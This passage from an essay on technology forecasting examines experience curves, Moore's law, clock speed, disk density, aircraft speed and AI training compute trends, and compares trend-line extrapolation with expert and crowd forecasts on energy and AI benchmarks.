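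Their forecast ranges may also be too narrow. They assumed that 0.19 of each shock carries over to the next year, which is the average in Lafond and colleagues' data. That value was consistent with the backtest errors, but some of Lafond and colleagues' other methods gave estimates of about 0.4, which would widen the ranges by about 11% on a logarithmic scale.

In a commentary in the same issue, *Crystal ball to foresee energy technology progress?* (2022), Trutnevyte, Zielonka and Wen credited the paper with reopening the discussion of probabilistic methods in energy modelling. The electrolyser forecast is the most open to doubt of the four. Way and colleagues acknowledge that its data series was short and volatile, and that its backtest was less accurate than the other three.

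CleanTechnica's *Major organizations low cost estimates on hydrogen electrolyzer systems indefensible* (2025) raises a further objection to low forecasts of this kind, though it isn't directed at Way's paper. The electrolyser is the only new component in a hydrogen plant, and the rest is mature equipment whose cost falls slowly. Suppose the electrolyser and the mature equipment each account for half the cost, and each doubling of production cuts the cost of the electrolyser by 20% and of the mature equipment by 5%. The first doubling cuts the cost of the whole plant by 12.5%. After ten doublings, the mature equipment makes up most of the cost, and the next doubling cuts the total by only about 7%. An experience curve fitted to the early years would therefore forecast costs that are too low.

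### Why complex designs improve more slowly

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009; final version 2011) offers an explanation for the shape and slope of the experience curve. Its model treats a technology as a set of components, each of which affects the costs of d components, including itself. An inventor picks a component at random, draws new random costs for all the components it affects, and keeps the change only if their combined cost falls.

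In the single-component case, each attempt draws a possible cost at random from an even spread between 0 and 1. If the current cost is c, the draw is cheaper with probability c, and the average saving when this happens is c/2. The expected saving per attempt is therefore c²/2, which falls to a quarter whenever the cost halves. After t attempts, the cost is roughly proportional to 1/t.

When a change affects d components, a better design needs low costs for all of them at once. The chance of finding one falls much faster as the technology improves, which gives

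cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component and equals 1 in the example above. At that value, doubling the number of attempts halves the cost if d is 1, cuts it by about 21% if d is 3, and by 11% if d is 6. The middle figure is close to the 20% that studies of experience curves often report.

In real designs, some components affect many others and some affect few. The component that is hardest to improve eventually accounts for most of the cost and determines how fast the whole technology improves. If a design has only one such bottleneck, its cost stays flat for long periods and then drops suddenly, but if it has several, their improvements average out and the cost declines steadily. A smooth record may therefore reflect a design without a single bottleneck, which is some reason to expect the decline to stay smooth.

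Coal power has a related bottleneck. The cost of building plants fell for much of the twentieth century, but fuel makes up about 40% of the total cost and its price has no downward trend. Farmer and Lafond concluded that this limits how cheap electricity from coal can become. The model does not include this limit, because it lets every component's cost approach zero.

McNerney and colleagues proposed comparing measured rates of improvement with engineers' diagrams of which components affect which others. This is difficult because nobody can measure γ separately or count attempts at innovation, and cumulative production is only a rough substitute for that count. Way and colleagues report that modular technologies, whose parts depend less on one another, seem to improve faster, but that modularity explains only a small fraction of the differences in rate. Forecasters therefore still have to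 estimate the slope from past costs.

### Which trends get studied

All three backtests draw on much the same database, which its creators assembled from whatever records they could find. Many of the series come from earlier publications on experience curves, and Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias. They think the traditional figure of a 20% cost reduction per doubling of cumulative production is almost certainly a product of such bias. Nagy and colleagues also required at least ten years of unbroken data, which excludes products that failed early. These choices make steady improvement look more common than it is. Way and colleagues state that inflation-adjusted costs have stayed roughly constant for the vast majority of technologies.

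Farmer and Lafond then removed 13 series that showed no significant improvement, including crude oil, petrol, corn, cane sugar and nuclear electricity. They applied this test to each complete series, so the selection used the later years that the backtest was supposed to hide. A technology whose cost fell at first and then rose again was more likely to be excluded, which probably made the remaining trends look more reliable. The effect on error size is less clear, because a flat price can be easy to forecast. Sugar, for example, was among the most predictable products in Nagy and colleagues' study.

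Of the 53 remaining series, 39 were for chemicals, a category that includes metals such as aluminium. Many came from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so their records stop just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the cost of the raw materials for plastics and solvents. Backtests on these series could not include the forecasts that the crisis would have made inaccurate. The chemical series also provide less evidence than the same number of independent series would, because the same economic conditions affected many of them in the same years.

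Ignoring quality makes progress look slower than it was. A modern television counts as one unit, just as an early one did, even though it is much better. Coal and nuclear plants had to become cleaner and safer, which raised their measured cost. Some series also record prices instead of costs, so changes in profit margins add noise. Farmer and Lafond expect better measurements to make the forecasts more accurate, so they regard their results as a lower bound on the accuracy that is possible.

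Forecasters still face these choices when they pick a new trend. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 study of rocket launches, uses an experience curve to forecast that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040. Its main scenario assumes that payloads keep growing at their average rate since 2010, which is about when costs began to fall faster, according to a statistical test. The study also tries growth rates from the past 10 and 30 years. Still, rockets became an attractive subject for a forecast partly because their costs had recently fallen so quickly.

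To check whether their results depended on a few technologies, Farmer and Lafond repeated the analysis 10,000 times with a random half of the series removed. The errors grew with forecast distance in the same way each time. They also extended the maximum distance from 20 years to 73, which changed the results little, although only the milk series is long enough for a 73-year forecast. These checks make it unlikely that a few unusual series produced the result, but they cannot correct for technologies that never entered the database.

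## Histories of single trends and what ended them

Several of the cost series in Farmer and Lafond's backtest contain a clear break. They judged that such breaks were not large or common enough to ruin trend forecasts on average, but that gives little assurance to someone who has to rely on one trend. The histories of individual trends show more about what keeps a trend going and what stops it.

### Components on a chip

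In 1965 Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every year and reach 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he had drawn a line through five data points covering 1959 to 1964.

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, predicted that the number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each component, then about 50, would keep doubling. This minimum exists because adding components to a chip spreads the cost of the package over more of them but also lowers the share of chips that work. He also considered what might stop this growth. Engineers could already pack a quarter of a million components into a square inch, so 65,000 would easily fit on a chip. He saw no fundamental limit on the share of chips that worked, and he expected flat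 circuits to be easy to cool.

The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in those ten years, so the outcome was about half the forecast. That is very good for a prediction of thousandfold growth based on five data points.

Moore, by then at Intel, returned to the subject in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). He split the growth since 1959 into three factors and asked whether each could continue.

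| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings | Moore's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 | Same rate for several years |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 | Same rate |
| Better use of the space | about 100 | 6.6 | At most another factor of 4 |

Early chips used much of their area for wiring and gaps between components. The densest memory chip of 1975 had hardly any wasted space left to remove, so the most important source of growth was running out. Moore concluded that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. His own figures imply a slightly faster pace, since larger chips and finer lines together supplied 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months. The Los Angeles Times also gives 21 months as the average from 1975 to 2005.

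The slower rate began almost at once, earlier than Moore had predicted. He had expected yearly doubling to last a little longer because of a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, but stray radiation corrupted the data in these chips and manufacturers stopped using them as memories.

Whether the trend has continued since then depends on what one counts. The Computer History Museum's *Moore's Law* reports that the number of transistors on the largest microprocessors doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010. In its 2010 roadmap, according to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*, the industry expected a doubling only every three years after 2013. Yet Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and Nvidia's Blackwell processor had 208 billion in 2024, which is still a doubling every two years. Blackwell, however, is a graphics processor made of two pieces of silicon joined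 in one package. Moore's original measure also depended on cost, and several industry analyses find that the cost of a transistor has hardly fallen since the early 2010s, although Intel has disputed this for its own chips.

### Clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. It rose from 33 million in Intel's fastest chip of 1990 to 1.5 billion (1.5 GHz) in 2000, and this trend had a theory behind it. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor k. A transistor's power is proportional to its capacitance, the square of its voltage and its switching frequency. Capacitance and voltage fall by a factor of k and the frequency can rise by k, so

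power ∝ (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k²

The transistor's area also falls by k², so each square millimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before. If k is 1.4, a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, runs 40% faster and gets no hotter. Moore had made the same point in one sentence of his 1965 article.

The calculation works only if the voltage keeps falling. Transistors leak a little current even when they are off, and the leakage rises roughly tenfold for every tenth of a volt cut from the switching threshold. Dennard's paper noted that this relationship does not scale down with the transistor. That hardly mattered when chips ran at 5 volts but mattered a great deal as they approached 1 volt. Once the voltage stops falling, the formula gives (1/k) × k = 1. Each transistor then uses as much power as before, so doubling the number of transistors in a square millimetre doubles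 the heat it produces.

The semiconductor industry's 2001 roadmap forecast that clock speeds would rise from 1.7 GHz that year to 6.7 GHz in 2007 and 11.5 GHz in 2010. In the same year, Patrick Gelsinger of Intel warned engineers that chips on the existing path would soon produce as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor. Intel reached 3.8 GHz in 2004 and cancelled a 4 GHz version. Its fastest desktop chips of 2010 ran at about 3.6 GHz, less than a third of the speed projected for that year. Two decades after the 2004 stall, its fastest chip reached 6.2 GHz in short bursts.

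Clock speed had also become a poorer measure of performance. Part of its growth came from dividing each instruction into more, shorter steps. The Pentium III used about 10 steps and the last Pentium 4 chips used 31, so a Pentium 4 did less work per clock cycle. The first Pentium 4s ran some programs more slowly than Pentium IIIs with lower clock speeds. After 2004, manufacturers put several processors on each chip. The total number of operations per second kept rising, but a program that could not divide its work among the processors gained little.

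### Hard disks

In *After Hard Drives—What Comes Next?* (2009), Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate, and Chang Soo Kim compared hard disks with 13 technologies that might replace them. They assumed that the density of data on a disk would keep growing by about 40% a year, and forecast that a 2.5-inch drive with two disks would hold more than 14 terabytes in 2020 and cost about $40. A typical drive in 2009 held half a terabyte and cost $100.

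The assumption had historical support, since density had risen from 2,000 bits per square inch in 1956 to about 100 billion in 2005, or 44% a year. But in 2020 a two-disk drive of that size held 2 terabytes, a seventh of the forecast, because capacity had grown by about 13% a year.

It was clear well before the deadline that the forecast would fail. The Register (2014) found that 2.5-inch drives stored at most 667 gigabytes per disk and wrote that the forecast "isn't going to happen". It quotes the forecast as 40 terabytes rather than 14, which makes the failure look worse, but even 14 terabytes would have required capacity to grow about 50% a year from then on.

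The main obstacle was that a disk stores each bit in a cluster of magnetic grains, and ordinary warmth can flip the grains if they are too small. Magnetic materials that resist this are also harder to write on. By 2012, according to CDRinfo's *Hard Drive Densities To Double by 2016*, the existing recording method was close to its limit. Seagate had a successor in its laboratory that heats each spot with a laser before writing. It expected to sell such drives in 2014, then in 2017, but did not ship them in large numbers until 2024. Demand also weakened because laptop makers switched to flash memory, which is faster and survives being dropped.

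Kryder and Kim expected flash to reach its technical limits before 2020. Manufacturers avoided those limits by stacking memory cells in layers instead of only making them smaller. Hard disks were still the cheapest per terabyte in 2020, so their comparison between technologies was more accurate than their extrapolation.

### Aircraft speed

The official air speed record was 127 miles an hour in 1913, and in 1953 a rocket-powered research aircraft, the X-1A, reached about 1,650, which works out to constant growth of 6.6% a year. At that rate, speeds would have reached about 4,000 miles an hour in 1967, and that year another rocket aircraft, the X-15, flew at 4,520. A forecast made in 1953 from this trend would therefore have held for 14 years. The same forecast gives about 178,000 miles an hour for 2026, but the X-15's record for a piloted, powered aircraft still stands.

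Forecasters of the time often drew curves that bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale. According to a widely repeated account, the US Air Force's research office plotted such a curve of speeds in 1953 and found that it reached orbital speed within about four years. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. In 1961 the engineer and science-fiction writer G. Harry Stine pointed out that the curve became vertical around 1982, which would have meant unlimited speed.

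The curves lasted as long as they did because people kept switching to new kinds of vehicle. Jets followed propeller aircraft, then came rocket aircraft and spacecraft, each with a higher top speed. The Apollo 10 crew reached nearly 25,000 miles an hour in 1969, far above the 6.6% line. A forecast for "the fastest vehicle" therefore held for some years after a forecast for passenger aircraft had failed.

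Airliners have cruised at roughly 550 to 600 miles an hour since the late 1950s. In the 1960s the US aviation authority expected a market for about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990, but airlines put only 14 Concordes into service. One reason is heat. Where the air comes to rest against an aircraft, its absolute temperature rises to

T × (1 + 0.2M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air and M is the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At high altitude this gives about 117°C at twice the speed of sound, which aluminium can just tolerate, and 335°C at three times. Concorde also burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Air forces lost interest too, since missiles could both catch fast bombers and do their job. The F-35 fighter has a lower top speed than the F-104,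 which entered service in 1958.

### Compute for training AI

In January 2022, Lohn and Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared later models with the trend in OpenAI's *AI and compute*, in which the compute used to train the largest models doubled every 3.4 months. Their report had the same title. On that trend, the largest model would have used about 20,000 petaflop/s-days when GPT-3 was released in 2020, but GPT-3 used about 3,600. By the end of 2021, the projected figure was just over a million. Megatron-Turing NLG, one of the largest models of that year, needed about 10,000, by the usual estimate from the number of parameters and the amount of training text.

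It is less clear when the trend broke. Lohn and Musser considered it more or less intact up to GPT-3, but a comparison with AlphaGo Zero suggests that it ended around the time OpenAI published it. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program and the most compute-intensive system in OpenAI's analysis, used roughly 1,700 petaflop/s-days in 2017. GPT-3 used only about twice as much two and a half years later, whereas doubling every 3.4 months would have given about a million petaflop/s-days.

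Epoch AI has since measured the growth with far more models. The doubling times in the table follow from the yearly growth rates.

| Measurement | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Largest runs | 2012–2018 | 11.5 times | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1 times | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest at any time | 2018–2024 | 4.2 times | 5.8 months |
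| Epoch AI, 2024 | The same, with two AlphaGo systems included | 2018–2024 | 3.3 times | 7.0 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Leading language models | since 2020 | 5 times | 5.2 months |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The two AlphaGo systems have a large effect for so few data points, making growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Epoch AI does not know what caused the slowdown around 2018, but tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the available hardware, so researchers could expand them quickly until they needed large, purpose-built clusters.

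The slower rate has proved accurate. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at the 2024 growth rate of 4.2 times a year gives 4.7 × 10²⁶. OpenAI's rate gives a figure more than 150 times too high. But developers now disclose little about their largest training runs, so the recent data points are estimates.

The growth in training computation has depended mainly on increased spending. Epoch AI finds that training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, while the computation bought per dollar of AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023. Together, these increases roughly account for the fivefold annual growth. What counts as computation has also changed. Lohn and Musser noted that the price of a standard operation barely changed between 2017 and 2021, and that newer chips trained models faster largely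 by using less precise numbers.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

The sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948 with the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will. Moore's forecast may have worked in a similar way. A new generation of chips requires new optics, chemicals, machines and designs from different companies, and each company loses money if it is ready years before the others. A shared expectation lets them all plan for the same date. Chip makers can also use it to estimate how good their rivals' products will be. The Computer History Museum's *2015* reports that companies treated Moore's law as a benchmark they had to meet to stay ahead of competitors, and from the 1990s the industry published detailed roadmaps based on it.

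It's hard to say how much difference it made that manufacturers used Moore's law as a target, because competition and demand would have pushed them in the same direction anyway. Mollick (2006) agrees that forecasts based on the law became production goals, but contrasts its glowing reputation with its actual performance. People have quoted doubling times of 12, 18 and 24 months as Moore's law. Over ten years these imply growth by factors of about 1,000, 100 and 32, so some version was likely to look right.

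An industry roadmap does not ensure that the next improvement is physically possible. The 2001 roadmap for clock speed failed within a few years. The disk industry's roadmap, described in AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014), projected 30% annual growth in density and 100-terabyte drives by 2025, but the largest drive in 2025 held 36 terabytes. Both industries had coordinated their plans, but neither had a solution to the physical problem it faced.

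Acting on a regularity can also destroy it. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated from past data depend on how people behaved under past policies, so they may fail when policy changes. This argument is now known as the Lucas critique. The standard example is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment that economists had found in historical data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

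inflation = expected inflation − 0.5 × (unemployment − 6)

with everything in percent. While people expect 2% inflation, the data show 2% inflation when unemployment is 6% and 3% inflation when it is 4%. A government might conclude that it can permanently cut unemployment by two points if it accepts one more point of inflation. But once people have learned to expect 3%, unemployment returns to 6% at that rate, and the government has only the extra inflation. In the United States, inflation and unemployment were both above 8% in 1975.

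The critique applies to trends that depend on what people expect or are allowed to do. It applies to trends in AI compute over time, because investors' beliefs about the next model determine how much they spend on hardware, and a change in export rules or safety law could alter the rate. It applies much less to a curve relating loss to compute, since publishing a forecast does not change how a network trains. Scores on a well-known test fall in between. Once developers start to aim at a test, its scores may become a worse guide to general ability, much as clock speed became a worse guide to performance when Intel designed chips to maximise it.

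### Conditions a forecaster can check

Popper objected that forecasters forget the conditions that trends depend on. In these five cases, forecasters could have examined at least four such conditions at the time.

**Distance to a known limit.** A forecast is safer when the growth it requires fits within the growth that remains before a known limit. In 1975 chip makers were using lines about 5 micrometres wide, and Moore expected no basic problem down to 1 micrometre. That left room for about 25 times the density, nearly as much as finer lines had contributed in the previous 16 years, so this limit did not threaten a ten-year forecast. Kryder and Kim's forecast required a 28-fold increase in capacity, but the recording method then in use had perhaps one or two doublings left, so nearly all of the forecast growth depended on a technology that nobody had yet sold.

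**Growth of the inputs.** Lohn and Musser calculated what it would cost to stay on OpenAI's 2018 trend line. At constant prices, the largest training run would cost more than the entire US economy produces in a year by June 2026. If the compute available per dollar doubled every two years, the date moved only to May 2027. The trend line rose more than tenfold a year, so falling prices made little difference, and the conclusion was reliable even though their estimates of future prices were rough. Carey had made a similar objection in 2018. Such a calculation shows only that a rate cannot last. Lohn and Musser expected growth in deep learning's use of compute to slow soon, but that use has still grown about fivefold a year.

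A trend can stop when the next step is not worth the money. Engineers knew how to build faster airliners after Concorde, but airlines could not make money from them. A forecaster in the 1960s could have asked how many passengers would pay several times the usual fare to save three or four hours. The growth of GPT models paused more briefly, partly for the same reason: developers could improve existing models more cheaply by training them to reason, as *Transformer* reported.

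When a trend continues only because people have started counting something else, a forecaster needs to know which measure matters for the decision at hand. Someone planning software in 2001 needed to know how fast a single processor would run, and the continuing growth in transistor counts was no help with that. Changing the measure is legitimate if the new quantity still serves the purpose for which people wanted the old one. A buyer who cares about storage, for example, has no reason to mind whether a memory chip is flat or layered.

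Epoch AI has analyzed its own trend in this way, much as Moore did in 1975. It attributes the growth in training compute since 2018 to more chips per run (1.7 times a year), longer runs (1.5 times) and faster chips (1.4 times). Run length is closest to its limit. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are not economically worthwhile, and projects that leading developers will reach that length around 2027. If run length has recently contributed a factor of 1.4 a year, losing it would cut compute growth from 5 times a year to about 3.6, unless developers add chips faster to compensate.

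Supply may become a limit later. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, and the leading laboratories can expand faster than that only by taking a larger share of the total, as Epoch AI points out. Cost is also closer to a limit than it was for OpenAI in 2018. If the cost of a training run grew by a factor of 3.5 a year, it would rise from $1 billion now to $1 trillion in five and a half years.

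### The weakness of case histories

Five cases are too few to show how reliable these checks are. They are also famous, and trends often become famous because they lasted unusually long or stopped abruptly. The causes are partly guesswork. Heat clearly stopped the rise in clock speed, but the disk industry faced a physical limit, a delayed successor technology, competition from flash and a wave of mergers in the same decade, and their effects are hard to separate. Hindsight also makes it easy to find a condition that was about to fail.

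The checks would also have raised false alarms. Chip engineers repeatedly predicted that printing circuits with light would stop working below a certain line width, at first about one micrometre, and manufacturers passed each limit. Kryder, one of the most experienced people in data storage, misjudged the limit for flash in the same study in which he overestimated hard disks. A forecaster who abandoned every trend with a known obstacle ahead would have missed much of the growth in computing since 1975.

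A fairer test would have people rate the four conditions for a large sample of trends, without knowing the outcomes, and check whether the ratings predicted which trends broke. Predictions that specify a condition and a date can also be scored one at a time. Epoch AI's estimate for the nine-month limit has a 90% range of 2025 to 2029, so within a few years it should be clear whether training runs stopped getting longer and, if so, whether compute growth then slowed.

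## Trend lines compared with expert forecasts

Trends sometimes break, but people making plans still need forecasts, so it matters whether any other method predicts better than the trend line. The main alternatives are more elaborate statistical models and expert judgment, and several contests have scored simple methods against one or the other.

### The Makridakis competitions

Since 1982 the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised competitions in which entrants receive the early part of many time series and forecast the rest. In the first, which used 1,001 series, mostly from business and economics, sophisticated methods were not generally more accurate than simple ones. In a smaller competition, which reported in 1993, expert forecasters could use their judgment and inside information about 29 series, but they did no better overall than simple formulas.

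Many of the successful simple methods were forms of exponential smoothing, which estimates the current level of a series by averaging its past values, with the most weight on recent ones. Adding an estimate of the recent slope turns this into a trend forecast. A damped trend lets the slope shrink with each step into the future:

forecast = level + slope × (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

Here h is the number of periods ahead and φ is a little below 1. If monthly sales are 100 units and rising by 5 a month, the straight-line forecast for ten months ahead is 150 units. With φ at 0.9, the damped forecast is 129, and damped forecasts for later months never go above 145.

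Damping often helped in the competitions because a measured slope is partly noise, and the steepest slopes are especially likely to be steep partly by chance. The Theta method, which won the third competition in 2000 on 3,003 series, has a similar effect. Rob Hyndman and Baki Billah later showed that it is equivalent to exponential smoothing with an added trend that has half the slope of a straight line fitted to the data.

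*The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) reports the fourth round, which increased the number of series to 100,000 and added machine learning methods. The benchmark was an average of three kinds of exponential smoothing, one of them damped. All six pure machine learning entries did worse than this benchmark, according to SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020). The winner combined exponential smoothing with a neural network and was nearly 10% more accurate than the benchmark. Most of the other leading entries averaged several statistical methods, and the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far-reaching contributions to the theory and practice of forecasting* calls combination "the king of the M4".

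Machine learning won the fifth round, which *M5 accuracy competition* (2020) describes. Entrants forecast 42,840 series of daily sales at Walmart 28 days ahead. The best entry was about 22% more accurate than the best simple benchmark, again a form of exponential smoothing, but only about 7.5% of the more than 5,500 teams beat that benchmark. The leading models learned from thousands of related products at once and also used prices and holidays. Someone forecasting the cost of a new technology seldom has nearly that much related data.

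These results may not carry over to decades of technological change. The fourth competition asked for forecasts at most 18 months ahead for monthly series and six years ahead for yearly ones. Brundage (2019), in *The M4 Forecasting Competition*, praised the contest but saw differences between it and forecasting in practice. Damping in particular could cause large errors over a long period. With φ at 0.9 a year, damping the transistor trend would limit the predicted fall in costs to a factor of 90, however long the forecast. Over the 37 years in Farmer and Lafond's data, costs fell by a factor of about 100 million.

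### Energy experts and solar power

Experts have a poor record of forecasting technology, even though they know about coming products and policies that a cost series leaves out. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, report that reviews of past forecasts found many of them inaccurate and seriously overconfident, with outcomes too often outside the experts' ranges.

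*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared expert and model-based forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Researchers had already asked experts to forecast the costs of these technologies. The models used the data available in various past years to project costs from either experience curves or trends over time. Their central forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and their ranges captured those costs better.

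Both the experts and the models expected too little progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change across the energy sector, driven by policies and by social and market forces. The six technologies shared many of the same influences, and the test used a single outcome year, which weakens the comparison. If progress had slowed everywhere instead, the more cautious forecasts would have done better. For 2030, the experts again generally gave narrower ranges than the models.

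The best-known expert failure in energy is the underestimation of solar power's growth. In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, projected 244 gigawatts for 2030. According to The Economist, capacity passed that level in 2016 and reached 1,419 gigawatts in 2023. The agency repeated the mistake in its reports for years, typically showing new installations levelling off just before they rose again. It has replied that its scenarios describe what would happen under particular policies and are not predictions, but governments and companies often used them as predictions.

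There was plenty of data for a trend line in this case. Capacity had grown by roughly 40% a year in the previous decade, and the agency's figure implied growth of about 12%. Extending the 40% trend gives about 240 gigawatts for 2016, which was a little low, and 2,600 for 2023, which was about 80% too high. Steady growth to the agency's figure gives about 110 gigawatts for 2023, a thirteenth of the actual total. Growth slowed, as the agency expected, but much later and by much less than its figure implied.

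Forecasts of solar costs had the same fault. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections from energy models for 2010 to 2020. The average projected fall in costs was 2.6% a year, and no projection exceeded 6%, but costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projected rate would reduce costs by 23%, while the actual rate would reduce them by 80%. Extending solar modules' long-run trend of 10% a year would have predicted a 65% fall.

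### Predictions for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, of the Hudson Institute, listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. They were right about home computers and pocket telephones and wrong about programmed dreams and individual flying platforms. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel of judges grade the list. The judges counted about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications as correct, but fewer than half in every other field.

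Albright's explanation was that computing and communications had long, steady trends in the cost and performance of their components. Kahn and Wiener could assume that a computer filling a room in 1967 would eventually be cheap enough for a home, but they had no measured trend to suggest that programmed dreams were coming. The comparison is between fields rather than forecasting methods, since nobody drew trend lines for the other items. The forecasts may also have been more ambitious in some fields than in others.

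### The MATH and MMLU contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks through Hypermind, which pays people for accurate forecasts. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the record was then 6.9%.

For June 2022, the forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports outcomes of 50.3% and about 68%, both in the far tails of the crowd's distribution. Recognition of actions in video also improved faster than expected, but resistance to deliberately altered images improved more slowly. The platform limited how wide a range people could enter, which explains part of the overconfidence. But Steinhardt had also paid a group with a strong record for an unrestricted forecast of MATH in 2026,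 and the 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

The MATH result depended heavily on one model, Google's Minerva, which raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day of the deadline. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

Trend lines would not have improved the forecasts for MATH or MMLU. MATH was a few months old and had only one record score, which is not enough to fit a line. MMLU had two comparable results, from models released eleven weeks apart. Extending a line through them gives about 90% for June 2022, which is further from the actual score than the crowd's forecast was.

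A little more information was available by July 2022, when Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023 in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022). The Hypermind figures in the table for 2023 are the medians as of July 2022.

| Test | Straight line | Hypermind | Steinhardt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | not possible | 12.7% | – | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | about 90% | 57.1% | – | 67.5% |
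| MATH, June 2023 | 85.1% | 64.1% | 73% | 69.6% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | about 85% | 72.5% | 82% | 86.4% |

On MATH, judgment clearly gave a better forecast than the trend line. Steinhardt had two records, one from before Minerva's jump and one from after it, and doubted that such a jump would repeat. On other benchmarks, large early gains had usually given way to slower ones, so Steinhardt guessed that progress would continue at 60% of its previous pace, which gives 71%. Steinhardt's research group also listed possible improvements to Minerva, such as a better way of choosing among its answers, and again arrived at 71%. Steinhardt then raised the forecast to 73% because the crowd's forecast on Metaculus, another forecasting site, was higher. An S-shaped curve through the two records would not have helped, since it gives about 88%.

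On MMLU, Steinhardt also expected progress to slow, to 75% of its earlier pace, but this time the trend line did slightly better than his forecast. The line was based on four comparable results over 20 months, with no single jump dominating the trend. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt graded both of his forecasts as about level with Metaculus and ahead of the other groups. Although he was grading himself, he had published the numbers and his reasoning a year before.

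### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute graded the forecasts on those questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025).

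The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| AI question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups also expected too much progress in climate technology. For machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, the median expert predicted 0.60 million tonnes a year in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, about the same as in 2022.

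Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it showed no sign of beating the trend rule either. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly, and both are easy for a mechanical rule to predict.

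The overall result is therefore weak evidence about the AI questions. The line through the two MATH records passes 100% before the end of 2023, so a forecaster looking ahead to 2024 would have had to use judgment to adjust it. The olympiad had no trend line because no AI system had a series of scores there.

### AI forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters did much better on 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* evaluates forecasts from a survey of 421 people, most of whom were early in AI careers and expected rapid progress. The starting scores below include OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, where it set a new record.

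| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Forecasters might have avoided their largest miss, on Cybench, by using a trend line. The best score had doubled from 17.5% in the four or five months since the test's release, and a straight line through those two results reaches 80% to 90% by the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that some forecasters had not extrapolated the trend and had simply reasoned that the test was hard. Others thought that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores in cybersecurity.

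But the same method would have failed on FrontierMath, where the record score had jumped from 2% to 24% within weeks. A straight line through those two scores passes 100% in early 2025, while the median forecast was within one percentage point of the outcome. Two scores are too few to fit a trend reliably, and the line's success on Cybench was partly luck.

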